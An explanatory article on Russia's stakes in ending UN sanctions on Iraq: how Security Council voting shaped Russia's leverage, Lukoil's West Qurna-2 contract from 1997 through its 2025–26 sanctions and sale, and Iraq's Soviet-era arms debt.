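# Lukoil's Iraqi oil contract and Soviet-era debt as Russian stakes in lifting UN sanctions

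## The UN sanctions on Iraq and where Russia's vote counted

From August 1990 to May 2003 the United Nations banned most trade with Iraq. The UN Security Council imposed the sanctions in response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. After a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out in early 1991, the Council kept them in force to make Saddam Hussein's government give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Russia, one of the Council's five permanent members, spent much of that period trying to loosen the sanctions. It had money at stake in an oil contract, Iraq's Soviet-era debt and a profitable trade in Iraqi crude. How much Russia's vote could help these interests depended on how the Council had written the sanctions, especially on what would happen if its members failed to agree.

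### The embargo and the terms for ending it

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the UN Security Council adopted *Security Council resolution 661 (1990)*, which ordered every state to stop importing Iraqi and Kuwaiti goods and to keep money from the Iraqi government. States also had to stop selling anything to either country except medical supplies and, "in humanitarian circumstances", food. The order applied even where companies had already signed contracts. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted for it, including the Soviet Union, whose seat Russia inherited when the Soviet state broke up at the end of 1991. Cuba and Yemen abstained. The resolution also set up a committee of all Council members to monitor how states carried out the embargo. This sanctions committee, or 661 Committee, later gained considerable power over what Iraq could buy.

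Iraq had left Kuwait by the spring of 1991, and the UN Security Council gave the embargo a new purpose in its ceasefire terms, *Resolution 687 (1991)*, which it adopted on 3 April. Iraq had to accept the destruction, under international supervision, of its chemical and biological weapons and of all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It also had to hand its nuclear-weapons-usable material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A new body, the Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect Iraqi sites.

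The Council then set different terms for ending each part of the embargo. Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying from Iraq, which in practice meant oil, would lapse once the Council had approved a scheme for paying war compensation out of Iraqi oil revenue and had agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament tasks. In paragraph 21, the Council promised only to review the ban on selling civilian goods to Iraq every sixty days, taking into account the Iraqi government's conduct and whether it had carried out all the relevant resolutions. The arms ban would stay until the Council decided otherwise.

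The permanent members disagreed about whether paragraph 22 was what it appears to be, a bargain that let Iraq export once it had disarmed. *Security Council Conflicts Over Sanctions* (Graham-Brown, 1995) described the split four years after the war. Russia, France and China thought Iraq was coming close to meeting the paragraph's terms. The United States and Britain wanted every sanction to stay until Iraq had complied with all relevant resolutions, which on some readings included Resolution 688, on the government's treatment of its own population. According to Graham-Brown, the United States had made clear that it wanted to keep the sanctions even if that obviously meant "moving the goalposts".

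### How the Council votes

The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*, requires nine affirmative votes for any substantive decision, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members".

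Read literally, that wording would require yes votes from all five permanent members. The Council has never applied it that way, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in a 1971 opinion on Namibia. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) explains that a resolution passes if it has nine votes in favour and no permanent member votes against it, however many of them abstain. A permanent member's "no" is called a veto when it blocks a resolution that would otherwise pass. An abstention only withholds one of the nine necessary votes. In 2020 the Council adopted a resolution on which four of the five permanent members had abstained (The Procedure of the UN Security Council, *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*).

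A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to stop it will usually abstain. The US Congressional Research Service's compilation *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003) lists the votes on all 39 Iraq resolutions that the Council adopted between 1992 and 2002, and Russia abstained on five of them. Abstentions can still defeat a resolution if they leave it with fewer than nine votes in favour. An October 1997 resolution demanding access for inspectors passed by ten votes to none with five abstentions, so two more abstentions would have defeated it without a veto.

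### Why Russia could not end the sanctions

None of the bans had an expiry date. The Council reviewed them periodically, but a review that ended in disagreement left them unchanged. In September 1998, after Iraq had suspended cooperation with the inspectors, the Council stopped holding the reviews, and the sanctions continued. The Council had stated the same principle for a different measure within days of setting the ceasefire terms, when it noted in *Resolution 689 (1991)* that the observer unit on the Iraq-Kuwait border "can be terminated only by a further decision of the Council".

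Ending the oil ban required the Council to act, and the United States or Britain could veto that action. Russia could not use its own veto to lift the ban, because a veto can only block a decision, and the decision that kept Iraqi oil off the market dated from 1990 and 1991. Graham-Brown calls this a "reverse veto", because any of the five permanent members could keep the sanctions in place by not being satisfied that Iraq had complied. Paragraph 22 arguably requires only "Council agreement", which need not take the form of a resolution. That reading would probably not have helped Russia, because two permanent members denied that Iraq had complied, so there was no agreement to record in any form.

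The Iraqi oil ban had no time limit, though the Council has put time limits on other sanctions. Galbraith cites a resolution of March 2001 that set certain measures for one year only. Had the oil ban carried the same limit, the United States and Britain would have needed nine votes to renew it every year, with no veto from Russia, China or France. Russia could then have ended the ban alone by voting against renewal. Under the same voting rule, a deadlock in the Council would have ended the sanctions instead of leaving them in place.

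In December 1999, the Council adopted Resolution 1284, which offered a partial way out of the sanctions. If Iraq cooperated "in all respects" with a new inspection body, the Council intended to suspend the import and export bans for 120 days at a time. According to *Iraq*, a 2007 Congressional Research Service report on the sanctions and the trade around them, the text implied that the Council would have to vote to start the suspension. Each renewal would also have required a vote. The United States and Britain could therefore have vetoed the suspension at the start and again roughly every four months, which made it a poor basis for an oil investment meant to pay off over decades.

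Russia needed the sanctions lifted because a foreign company developing a large new oil field needs years of open investment, equipment deliveries and legal exports. Russia could have ignored the sanctions, as some of Iraq's neighbours did, but smuggling suits oil that is already flowing and a buyer just across the border. The same Congressional Research Service report cites a UN inquiry's estimate that Iraq earned about $11 billion between 1990 and 2003 by selling oil outside UN control, mostly to Jordan, Syria and Turkey. The United States knew of these sales and did not punish them.

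### The oil-for-food programme

The embargo cut off the oil income Iraq used to buy food and medicine, and living conditions worsened sharply. In 1991 the Council offered to let Iraq sell $1.6 billion of oil every six months for humanitarian purchases. Iraq refused, calling the offer too small and an infringement of its sovereignty. The Council made a better offer in April 1995 with Resolution 986, which allowed sales of $1 billion every ninety days. Iraq accepted in May 1996 and began exporting oil under the scheme that December. The Council raised the ceiling to about $5.3 billion every six months in 1998 and abolished it at the end of 1999.

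According to the Congressional Research Service, Iraq's state oil marketing company negotiated each contract with a buyer of its choosing. A panel of oil experts reporting to the sanctions committee checked the contract and the price. The buyer then paid the UN instead of Iraq, into an escrow account at the New York branch of a French bank. In the programme's later years, 59 per cent of the money paid for goods for the part of Iraq that Baghdad controlled, 13 per cent for supplies for the Kurdish north, and 25 per cent for compensation to victims of the invasion of Kuwait. The rest covered UN costs.

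Spending went through similar steps. Iraq chose its suppliers and signed contracts with them under a distribution plan that the UN had approved. The contracts then went to the sanctions committee. After a contract had cleared and border inspectors had confirmed that the goods had arrived, the supplier was paid from the escrow account. Over its life the programme brought in about $64 billion from 248 oil buyers. The UN held the money throughout, but Saddam Hussein's government chose whom to trade with, and Russian firms benefited from its choices.

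Resolution 986 authorised the oil sales for an initial 180 days, after which the Council had to renew them. Without renewal, this exception to the embargo would lapse, but the embargo itself would remain in force until the Council acted to lift it.

### Where a Russian refusal had an effect

Russia's vote mattered most when another country proposed a new measure, because Russia could veto it. This applied to new penalties on Iraq, such as the travel restrictions the Council placed on Iraqi officials in November 1997, and to the 2001 US plan for "smart sanctions", which would have freed most civilian trade while tightening controls on smuggling. A veto could protect Iraq from harsher measures, but it would leave the existing embargo in place without bringing the end of sanctions any closer. Vetoing smart sanctions would also have kept the stricter rules on civilian goods.

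Inspection mandates were more awkward for Russia. UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and no UN weapons inspectors worked there again until November 2002. Russia abstained on Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. A veto would have spared Iraq a new inspection regime, but it would have left UNSCOM with a mandate that Iraq would not let it carry out. Without inspectors, nobody could certify that Iraq had disarmed, which was the condition for ending the oil ban. A veto would also have blocked the resolution's other provisions, including the removal of the ceiling on oil sales and the offer to suspend sanctions.

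Russia could have stopped all legal Iraqi oil sales at the end of any period of the oil-for-food programme by vetoing its renewal. It had little reason to do so, because the full embargo would have returned, along with the shortages that the programme existed to relieve, and Russian oil traders would have lost their business. The United States and Britain were in a similar position, since they would have taken the blame for the hunger that followed a veto of theirs. Renewals therefore became occasions for bargaining. The Council attached other changes to them, such as a cut in the share of oil revenue going to compensation in December 2000, and when members could not agree on terms, it extended the programme for short periods. The Congressional Research Service list includes extensions of two weeks and then one week in late 1999, one month in June 2001 and nine days in November 2002.

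Russia had no special status in the sanctions committee. The committee decided by consensus, so any of its fifteen members, permanent or elected, could block a proposal. Any member could also place a hold on a contract for goods going to Iraq. The United States used this power heavily to keep out civilian items with possible military uses, and by May 2002 it had almost $5 billion of goods on hold. Russia could not lift an American hold, and placing its own would only have kept more goods out of Iraq, some of them perhaps from Russian suppliers. Its power to block was more useful when another member proposed tighter rules or stricter enforcement. Russian companies needed the consent of every other member. The Russian firms Tatneft and Slavneft won permission in 2000 and 2001 to drill in existing Iraqi fields because neither Washington nor London objected.

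The sanctions' lack of an expiry date worked in Russia's favour for a few weeks in the spring of 2003. US-led forces overthrew Saddam Hussein in April, and the United States now wanted the sanctions lifted so that Iraq could sell oil freely. That required a new resolution, which Russia could veto. A veto would have left the embargo legally in force against a country under American occupation, and anyone who bought Iraqi oil could have been accused of breaking it. The Council lifted the sanctions on 22 May 2003 with Resolution 1483.

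### The three stakes

The Russian oil company Lukoil signed a contract in 1997 to develop the West Qurna-2 field in southern Iraq, but it could earn nothing from the contract until the sanctions ended. Iraq also owed Russia several billion dollars in Soviet-era debt, which Russia could not collect under the sanctions because the UN account that held Iraq's oil money did not pay old creditors. *Tracing Iraqi Sovereign Debt Through Defaults and Restructuring* (Hinrichsen, 2019) attributes almost all of Iraq's foreign debt, of which this was a part, to the country's war with Iran in the 1980s. However, Russian companies also profited from privileged access to Iraqi oil under the oil-for-food programme, an advantage that depended on the sanctions because it would lose its value once Iraq could sell freely.

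## The West Qurna-2 contract, from 1997 to 2026

### The 1997 agreement

In March 1997 Lukoil, one of Russia's largest oil companies, signed a contract to develop part of West Qurna, an oil field about 65 kilometres north-west of the Iraqi port of Basra. Iraq had split the field into two projects, and Lukoil's was the second, West Qurna-2. Lukoil held more than half of the project and an Iraqi company held a quarter. The rest belonged to Zarubezhneft, a Russian state-owned oil company that works abroad, and Machinoimport, a Russian equipment trader that dated from Soviet times.

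The four signed a 23-year production-sharing agreement, a contract under which an oil company pays to develop a field and takes part of the oil as repayment and profit. The Washington Institute's *Oil, Business, and the Future of Iraqi Sanctions* (November 1997), the think tank's list of publicly reported oil deals, values the agreement at about $4 billion. It puts West Qurna's proven reserves at 7 to 8 billion barrels and its projected output at 600,000 barrels a day, the highest of the ten fields listed.

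The $4 billion is likely what the partners expected to spend on wells, pipelines and treatment plants over the life of the project. It cannot be the value of the oil, because 600,000 barrels a day would have brought in $3.9 billion every year at $18 a barrel, roughly the price of crude in 1997. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what Lukoil stood to earn, which depended on the oil price, how the partners divided the oil and when production could start.

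### Spending that the embargo blocked

According to the Washington Institute, the Russian companies had to spend $200 million while the sanctions were still in place and lend Iraq another $100 million to buy equipment. Two Chinese state companies took on a similar obligation at the much smaller al-Ahdab field, committing at least $660 million to its development. An Iraqi official described the French companies Elf Aquitaine and Total as "on the verge of signing" for Majnoon and Nahr 'Umar, two fields almost as large as West Qurna, but both companies said they would finalise nothing until the sanctions ended.

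Lukoil could legally do little of what it had promised. The $100 million loan would have broken the embargo outright, and any member of the sanctions committee could have blocked shipments of rigs, pipes and pumps. Lukoil also could not legally collect its earnings, because the proceeds from its share of the oil would have gone into the UN escrow account, on which foreign partners had no claim.

The oil-for-food programme could cover the drilling that the committee approved for Tatneft and Slavneft, because Iraq could buy the service much as it bought other imports. It could not cover a deal in which a foreign company used its own capital to open a new field in return for a share of the oil over two decades.

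That left Lukoil with preparatory work, such as studying geological data, designing installations and maintaining contacts in Baghdad. In its own history of the project, Lukoil covers these years in a single line, saying the project was "frozen" because of the UN sanctions.

Under the spending clause, Lukoil would help to break the embargo if it spent the money in Iraq, but if it held back, Iraq could accuse it at any time of neglecting the contract. Iraq complained that Lukoil had failed to start work, and cancelled the agreement in December 2002. Lukoil argued that the sanctions had made the work impossible. The embargo was a real obstacle, but it had been in force for more than six years when Lukoil signed the contract, so the company knew what it was promising.

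### The other Russian field deals

Russian companies were discussing many Iraqi projects in 1997 but had signed very few contracts. Apart from West Qurna-2, the Washington Institute lists two signed Russian deals. Zarubezhneft and Rosneft had agreed with Iraq on a joint drilling venture, and Machinoimport had signed a protocol to inspect the existing capital at West Qurna. Neither deal gave a Russian company a share of a field's oil.

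Everything else was talk, some of it more advanced than the rest:

- Zarubezhneft and Machinoimport were trying to settle terms for a deeper layer of the North Rumaila field, which would have raised that field's output to about 500,000 barrels a day.
- Lukoil had opened negotiations on a further installation at West Qurna, and Machinoimport on the Luhais and Suba fields.
- Kondpetroleum and Sidanko, two smaller Russian companies, had begun negotiating for the Rafidain field.
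- A Russian consortium was discussing whether to join a Turkish gas project at Mansuriyah and its neighbouring fields.
- Four companies, Lukoil among them, had expressed interest in upgrading the equipment that injects water into North Rumaila to keep up its pressure.

Estimates of Russia's oil interests in Iraq therefore depend heavily on whether they include the talks. Companies from more than twenty other countries were also talking to Iraq. Nine American firms had told Baghdad they were interested in its fields, including Chevron, which negotiated for West Qurna-2 in 2026.

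### What delay and cancellation did to the contract's value

Delay costs an oil company money even if it eventually gets every barrel, because a profit that arrives in ten years is worth less than the same profit now. To get a rough idea of the loss, suppose that West Qurna-2 produces the planned 600,000 barrels a day for 20 years and that the foreign partners together make $1 of profit on each barrel after recovering their costs, or $219 million a year. Suppose also that they discount future profits at 10 per cent a year, so that $1.10 next year is worth $1 today. These are round numbers for illustration, and the contract's real profit terms may have been quite different.

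If sanctions delay the first oil by *n* years and the chance that Iraq cancels the contract is *p*, the expected value of the contract today is:

(1 − p) × $219 million × 8.51 ÷ 1.1ⁿ

The 8.51 is the present value of $1 a year for 20 years at a 10 per cent discount rate. The last column of the table below assumes, more harshly, that the contract's end date stays fixed, so each year of delay also loses a year of production.

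| Delay to first oil | Value with 20 full years of production | The same, with a 50 per cent chance of cancellation | Value if the end date stays fixed, with no cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.86 billion | $0.93 billion | $1.86 billion |
| 2 years | $1.54 billion | $0.77 billion | $1.48 billion |
| 5 years | $1.16 billion | $0.58 billion | $1.03 billion |
| 10 years | $0.72 billion | $0.36 billion | $0.52 billion |

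At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a ten-year delay cuts the contract's value by about 60 per cent, or by more than 70 per cent if the end date stays fixed. A company investing in Iraq in 1997 would probably have demanded a higher return. At 15 per cent, the same delay cuts the value by three quarters, even if production still runs for the full 20 years.

The model also helps explain why Lukoil would have been slow to spend its $200 million. With a ten-year delay and even odds of cancellation, the contract has an expected value of $360 million, and the required spending is more than half of that. The partners could recover their costs only from the field's oil, so a cancellation would have cost them the $200 million as well as the future profit. Spending as little as possible while keeping the contract alive was cheaper, as long as Iraq tolerated it.

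The risk of cancellation mattered to Lukoil as much as the timing of first oil, and the earlier start could carry the higher risk. In a hypothetical comparison, either the Security Council lifts sanctions with Saddam Hussein still in power and first oil comes after five years, or a war removes him and first oil comes after two. Receiving the profits three years earlier makes them worth a third more, but Lukoil still does better with the longer wait if the chance that the new government would cancel the contract is above about 25 per cent. This threshold is the same whatever the profit per barrel, but it assumes that Saddam Hussein's government would honour the contract, which the events of December 2002 showed to be an unsafe assumption.

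Lukoil therefore had reason to want the sanctions to end early, but it also needed them to end under an Iraqi government that accepted the 1997 agreement. This makes the West Qurna-2 contract a creditor-style stake, meaning a financial claim whose value depends on the sanctioned party surviving and being allowed to pay.

### Lukoil's return on a service contract

The governments that followed Saddam Hussein's did not revive the 1997 agreement. In 2009 Iraq auctioned the rights to its large fields but offered only service contracts, under which a company recovers its costs and earns a fixed fee per barrel but gets no share of the oil's value. On 12 December 2009, nearly two years after Russia wrote off most of Iraq's Soviet-era debt, Lukoil and the Norwegian company Statoil won West Qurna-2. They asked for a fee of $1.15 a barrel and promised to raise output to 1.8 million barrels a day, three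 times the 1997 projection. They signed the contract on 31 January 2010.

Lukoil's stake rose to 75 per cent in 2012, when it bought out Statoil. The remaining 25 per cent belonged to the North Oil Company, an Iraqi state firm, which took a quarter of the fee. Lukoil paid all the project's costs and was reimbursed for them. Its 75 per cent share of the $1.15-a-barrel fee comes to about 86 cents a barrel before Iraqi profit tax, or roughly $150 million a year at an output of 480,000 barrels a day.

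A production-sharing agreement could have paid Lukoil far more. If oil sells for $60 a barrel and costs $10 to produce, a company entitled to 5 per cent of the difference earns $2.50 a barrel, more than twice the West Qurna-2 fee. Its income also rises with the oil price, while a fixed fee stays the same. Iraq paid Lukoil in crude oil under the service contract, but calculated the number of barrels from the market price, so a higher price meant fewer barrels. The fixed fee did expose Lukoil to less risk, since a fall in the oil price would not have reduced it.

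The 1997 agreement seems to have given Lukoil little advantage in 2009. The company had to bid for the field at auction, and it won the same type of contract that Iraq was offering to everyone. Its years of planning may have helped it judge how low a fee it could accept, and its history with the field may have made it keener to win.

Commercial production began on 29 March 2014, 17 years after the original signing. Lukoil could start to recover its costs only after the field had produced 120,000 barrels a day for 90 days in a row, a condition it met in June. In August it shipped its first million barrels of compensation oil to its refinery in Italy. By the end of the year the field was producing 380,000 barrels a day.

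After that fast start, output grew slowly. Even before production began, Lukoil and Iraq had cut the planned peak from 1.8 million barrels a day to 1.2 million and extended the contract from 2030 to 2035. A new development plan in 2018 lowered the target again, to 800,000, when the field was producing around half that. In November 2023 the two sides extended the contract by another ten years, to 2045, as S&P Global's *Lukoil to work on doubling output to 800,000 b/d* (2023) reported. Lukoil said the extension came with "better conditions" and again promised to reach 800,000 barrels a day, but gave no date.

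### Sanctions on Lukoil and Iraq's takeover

Lukoil had nearly twenty years left on this contract when the United States sanctioned Lukoil and Rosneft on 22 October 2025 to press Russia into a ceasefire in Ukraine. Britain sanctioned both companies the same month. In the 1990s, Russia could bargain in the Security Council over the sanctions that kept Lukoil out of the field. Russia's veto could not help Lukoil in 2025, because the new sanctions were national measures that Washington and London could adopt and keep in force without a UN vote.

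Iraq reacted within weeks. JPT's *Lukoil Declares Force Majeure at West Qurna-2*, an article in a petroleum engineers' journal, cites Reuters reports that Baghdad suspended its payments to Lukoil, in cash and oil, and that the state marketing company cancelled three shipments of Lukoil's crude. The field was then producing about 480,000 barrels a day, 8 to 9 per cent of Iraq's output. In early November Lukoil declared force majeure, a legal notice that events outside its control prevented it from carrying out the contract. It told the Iraqi oil ministry that it would leave the project if nothing had changed within six months.

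Lukoil was trying to sell its foreign business at the same time. The Swiss trading firm Gunvor offered to buy it, but the US Treasury refused to license the sale and on 6 November called Gunvor "the Kremlin's puppet". In January 2026 Lukoil conditionally agreed to sell the business to Carlyle, an American private equity firm, but that sale also needed the Treasury's approval.

Without waiting for a buyer, the cabinet instructed the state-owned Basrah Oil Company on 7 January to run the field. The company hired the Italian engineering firm Bonatti and a local firm, Hilal Al Basra, for six months, with an option to renew once, according to The National's *Iraq tightens control over West Qurna-2 oilfield as sanctions force Lukoil retreat*. Iraq planned to pay for the work by selling oil from Majnoon, one of the fields French companies had hoped to develop in the 1990s.

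Basrah Oil Company described the arrangement as a "force majeure mitigation measure", and an Iraqi official told The National that it needed Lukoil's approval, which the company had not yet given. So in February Iraq was still treating Lukoil as a party to the contract, even though it had stopped paying the company and taken over the work.

### Chevron's negotiations

Iraq was already talking to Chevron, an American company, about replacing Lukoil. In February 2026 Chevron signed four preliminary agreements with the oil ministry, including one to transfer management of West Qurna-2 from Lukoil (Watkins, 2026, *Chevron Moves to Take Over Russia's Most Prized Iraqi Oil Field*). A non-disclosure agreement on 1 July allowed the two sides to exchange data on the field. Iraq's new prime minister, Ali Al Zaidi, had pledged to give priority to American firms and was about to visit Washington (Mahmoud,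 2026, *Iraq signs non-disclosure deal with Chevron to assess West Qurna 2 oilfield*). In September Chevron also signed an agreement to give Basra Oil Company technical advice. Lee (2026), in *Chevron Signs Advisory Agreement with Basra Oil Company*, describes this as support for the Iraqi company during the negotiations over the field.

In October Chevron agreed to pay $200 million as an advance on the signing bonus for a future contract, in return for exclusive negotiating rights (Van Heuvelen, 2026, *Chevron commits $200 million toward West Qurna 2 contract*). It is unclear how long those rights last. Watkins wrote in October that Chevron had just secured one year, but in a later article, *Why Iraq Fast-Tracked Chevron's West Qurna 2 Deal* (2026), he wrote that the year ends in February 2027.

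The end date may not matter, because the oil ministry and Chevron had agreed on the contract by 3 November, when the oil minister met Chevron's head of business development. A signing was expected before the end of 2026. *Chevron and Iraq Near Deal on West Qurna 2 Contract* (Lee, 2026) attributes this account to the ministry. Neither side appears to have announced a signing by early December.

### The sale of Lukoil International

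The Carlyle deal never closed. On 25 November 2026 a group led by Eldridge, the investment firm of the American billionaire Todd Boehly, agreed to buy Lukoil International, which holds Lukoil's foreign assets. *US-led consortium agrees to acquire assets from Russian oil company Lukoil* (Associated Press, 2026) lists the other members as an investment company from the United Arab Emirates, a New York investment bank and the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a government lender. The DFC would receive an ownership interest on behalf of the United States, whose sanctions forced Lukoil to sell.

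The buyers would acquire shares in Lukoil and other Russian companies from Western investors, who have been largely unable to use them since 2022, and give those shares to Lukoil in exchange for its foreign business. They would pay no cash to Russia. *Зарубежный бизнес ЛУКОЙЛа может купить консорциум с Тоддом Боэли* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, values the shares at $10 billion and quotes a source who calls the deal the "only option" for Lukoil. *The U.S. Government's Deal to Buy Lukoil's Assets, Explained* (Hanley, 2026) values the foreign assets at $20 billion. By these estimates, Lukoil would receive about half of what its foreign assets are worth.

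Accounts differ on when Lukoil could use the shares. Inquisitr's *Boehly-led Eldridge group agrees to buy Lukoil's international assets* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that, according to the consortium, they would stay in a restricted account for five years or until the sanctions are lifted. It also reports that, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Washington think tank that published Hanley's analysis, the shares would be held in the United Arab Emirates, outside US jurisdiction, and Lukoil could use them after five years even if the sanctions remained. Under the consortium's version, Lukoil would again hold a claim that could turn into money if sanctions ended, though this time the United States would decide whether to end them.

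The deal still needs the Treasury's approval and has opponents in Congress. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says it circumvents a congressional ban on DFC investment in Russia. The Treasury had earlier said a sale must not give Lukoil a windfall, "including through asset or share swaps". Lukoil says it is still negotiating with other possible buyers.

The published terms do not settle whether West Qurna-2 is part of the sale. Enerdata's *Eldridge-led consortium announces acquisition of Lukoil International* (2026) describes a purchase of the whole company, and Lukoil has announced only the exclusion of Kazakhstan, so Iraq would seem to be included. A photo caption in Fitzgerald (2026), *US-led group reaches deal to acquire Lukoil's global assets*, mentions assets in the Middle East, but it could be referring to Lukoil's 10 per cent stake in a gas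 project in the United Arab Emirates.

The consortium's production figure, however, appears to exclude West Qurna-2. The consortium says that Lukoil International's operations currently produce the equivalent of about 350,000 barrels of oil a day across 11 countries. In early 2026 West Qurna-2 alone was producing an estimated 460,000 to 480,000. Lukoil's 75 per cent share would be around 350,000, leaving nothing for its fields in Azerbaijan, Uzbekistan, Egypt and elsewhere. The figure could include the Iraqi field only if the consortium counted the much smaller quantity of oil that Lukoil received as payment, and Iraq suspended those payments in 2025.

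Iraq has also taken $200 million from Chevron towards a new contract for the same field, which it would hardly have done if it expected the Eldridge group to take over Lukoil's role there. The buyers will probably not get a working oil field in Iraq, but they may still acquire any claim Lukoil has against Iraq for costs the company had not recovered when the payments stopped.

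## Iraq's Soviet-era debt and what Russia recovered

In the 1980s the Soviet Union sold weapons to Saddam Hussein's government on credit. Iraq stopped paying around the time it invaded Kuwait, and Russia inherited the claim when the Soviet Union broke up. In February 2008 Russia forgave about $12 billion of the debt and settled for $900 million.

### Weapons on credit

In 1979 Iraq had $35 billion in foreign reserves and hardly any foreign debt. The next year it invaded Iran, and bombing soon cut its oil exports by three quarters. Hinrichsen writes that the government used up its reserves and then borrowed from states that wanted to stop Iran from winning and cared little whether Iraq could repay. The Gulf states lent about $40 billion. The Soviet Union supplied arms, at first through its Eastern European allies. According to AsiaNews (2004), a Catholic news agency, most of what Iraq owed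 Moscow was for fighter jets, helicopters and radar.

Iraq was paying late well before the sanctions. By the mid-1980s some suppliers were waiting as long as forty months, though Iraq kept up payments on most of its loans until the end of the decade. In 1989 those payments would have taken more than half of its oil revenue. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN embargo made payment illegal. The Washington Times' *Russia slashes $9 billion from Iraq debt* (2004) reports that Alexei Kudrin, Russia's finance minister, said Iraq had not serviced its debt to Russia since the early 1990s. He added that the two countries had had no contact since 1994, presumably meaning contact about the debt.

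Russia acquired the claim in 1992 and 1993, when it took on all of the Soviet Union's foreign debts and most of the other former republics gave up their share of Soviet foreign assets in return. The assets were worth about $150 billion on paper, against $97 billion of debts, but most were loans to poor or friendly governments that had bought Soviet arms, and few of those governments were paying. *Russia's Role in Evolution of Paris Club*, an account by Storchak, a Russian deputy finance minister, says that debtors were due to pay Russia about $10 billion in 1992 and paid $120 million. Storchak lists Iraq among a dozen former political partners of the Soviet Union that expected Russia to forgive practically everything they owed.

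Iraq's Soviet-era debt was in dollars, and in that respect it was a better claim than most. About 95 per cent of Soviet lending was in roubles, and after the rouble collapsed some debtors tried to repay at the new, almost worthless rate.

### How large the debt was

Most published figures for the debt fall between $3.45 billion and $12.9 billion. The lowest comes from the Paris Club, an informal group of creditor governments that negotiates debt relief jointly. *Iraq's Debt Relief* (Weiss, 2011) reproduces the club's July 2003 list, which excludes interest. The Washington Institute put the debt at $5 billion at the end of 1990 but did not say whether that included interest. Around the 2003 invasion, officials and journalists usually put it at $7 billion to $8 billion; Reuters' *Putin says Russia may forgive Soviet-era Iraq debt* (2003) used the higher number.

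Later Russian figures were higher. The Finance Ministry put the debt at $8.9 billion, including interest, on 1 January 2004, according to Prime-TASS's *Russia expects ‘understanding’ from Paris Club after cancelling Iraq debt* (2004). Kudrin put it at $10.5 billion that November. By the final settlement, the total was $12.9 billion, according to Dawn's *Russia writes off $12bn Iraq debt* (2008).

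If interest alone explains the differences, these are the annual growth rates that the figures imply:

| From | To | Years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.45 billion, treated as the balance at the end of 1990 | $8.9 billion, January 2004 | 13 | 7.6% |
| $5 billion, end of 1990 | $8.9 billion, January 2004 | 13 | 4.5% |
| $5 billion, end of 1990 | $12.9 billion, February 2008 | 17.1 | 5.7% |
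| $8.9 billion, January 2004 | $10.5 billion, November 2004 | 0.9 | 20% |
| $10.5 billion, November 2004 | $12.9 billion, February 2008 | 3.2 | 6.6% |

Most of these are ordinary rates for an unpaid dollar loan. The American claim on Iraq grew at a similar pace, a little over 5 per cent a year, from $2.2 billion when Iraq defaulted in 1991 to about $4.1 billion when Saddam Hussein fell. The $5 billion figure may therefore be the better measure of what Iraq owed Moscow in 1990. It could be higher than the Paris Club's figure because it included interest already overdue, or covered commercial debts as well as government ones.

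The jump during 2004 is too large to be interest. *Iraq Offers Russia 'Leading Role' In Reconstruction* (2004), by the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, cites Russian media that divided the debt into $8.5 billion owed to the state and $1.5 billion in commercial debts. Adding $1.5 billion to the ministry's $8.9 billion gives $10.4 billion, so Kudrin had probably started to include the commercial debts.

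The debt consisted of the unpaid price of the goods, the interest Iraq had agreed to pay on it, and late interest, which creditors charge on missed payments. Governments set their own rates and penalties for late interest, so two countries that had lent the same amount in 1985 could claim different sums in 2004. Kudrin put the penalties at about 30 per cent of the debt, according to Bloomberg's *Russia to write off half of Iraq debt, minister says* (2004). Of the $10.5 billion, then, roughly $3.5 billion was principal and at least $3.2 billion was late interest. The remaining $3.8 billion or so would have been ordinary interest and the commercial debts.

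Some estimates were much higher. AsiaNews mentions up to $16 billion with interest, plus $52 billion for contracts that were never carried out, many of them in oil. The $52 billion was not debt in the usual sense, since nobody had lent Iraq that money.

### What stood in the way of repayment

While the embargo lasted, Iraq could not lawfully repay any of its debt to Russia. Its legal oil revenue was in the UN account, and Russia would have broken the embargo by accepting money from smuggled oil.

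The Security Council had also put other claimants first. After the war over Kuwait, it set up a commission to compensate victims of the invasion and gave it up to 30 per cent of Iraq's oil export revenue, taken before Iraq received anything. The Council cut the share to 25 per cent in December 2000 and to 5 per cent in May 2003. A quarter of the $64 billion that the oil-for-food programme earned is $16 billion, more than Russia ever claimed. The commission eventually awarded $52 billion, and Iraq did not finish paying until 2022, according to *The External Political Impacts of Rescheduling Iraq’s Debts Post-2003* (Abdalhudee, 2026).

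Behind the war victims stood the other lenders. Weiss puts Iraq's foreign debt after Saddam Hussein's fall at about $130 billion:

- $67.4 billion to governments outside the Paris Club, mostly in the Gulf
- $42.5 billion to Paris Club governments, including Russia
- $20 billion to banks, suppliers and other commercial creditors
- $0.5 billion to international institutions

Russia's $8.9 billion was about 7 per cent of the total. If Iraq had set aside $3 billion a year for old debts once sanctions ended, roughly a tenth of its yearly crude earnings from 2005 to 2007, and divided it in proportion to the claims, Russia would have received about $205 million a year. Interest on its claim at 4.5 per cent would have been $400 million a year, so the debt would have kept growing despite the payments.

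The Council did affirm that Iraq's debt to Russia was valid. Resolution 687, which set the 1991 ceasefire terms, declared that Iraq's statements since the invasion repudiating its foreign debt had no legal force, and it demanded that Iraq keep up its repayments scrupulously. It left debts from before the invasion to the normal channels between debtors and creditors, which kept them out of the compensation fund. But the Council kept its payment ban in place, which prevented Iraq from legally making these repayments.

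This gave Iraq a reasonable argument that it owed no interest for the years when paying was illegal. Abdalhudee writes that the Paris Club nevertheless counted interest from 1992 on, and that this doubled the debt. The creditors could answer that Iraq had brought the embargo on itself by invading Kuwait and had already been missing payments before the invasion. No court decided the question, because the creditors cancelled far more than the disputed interest.

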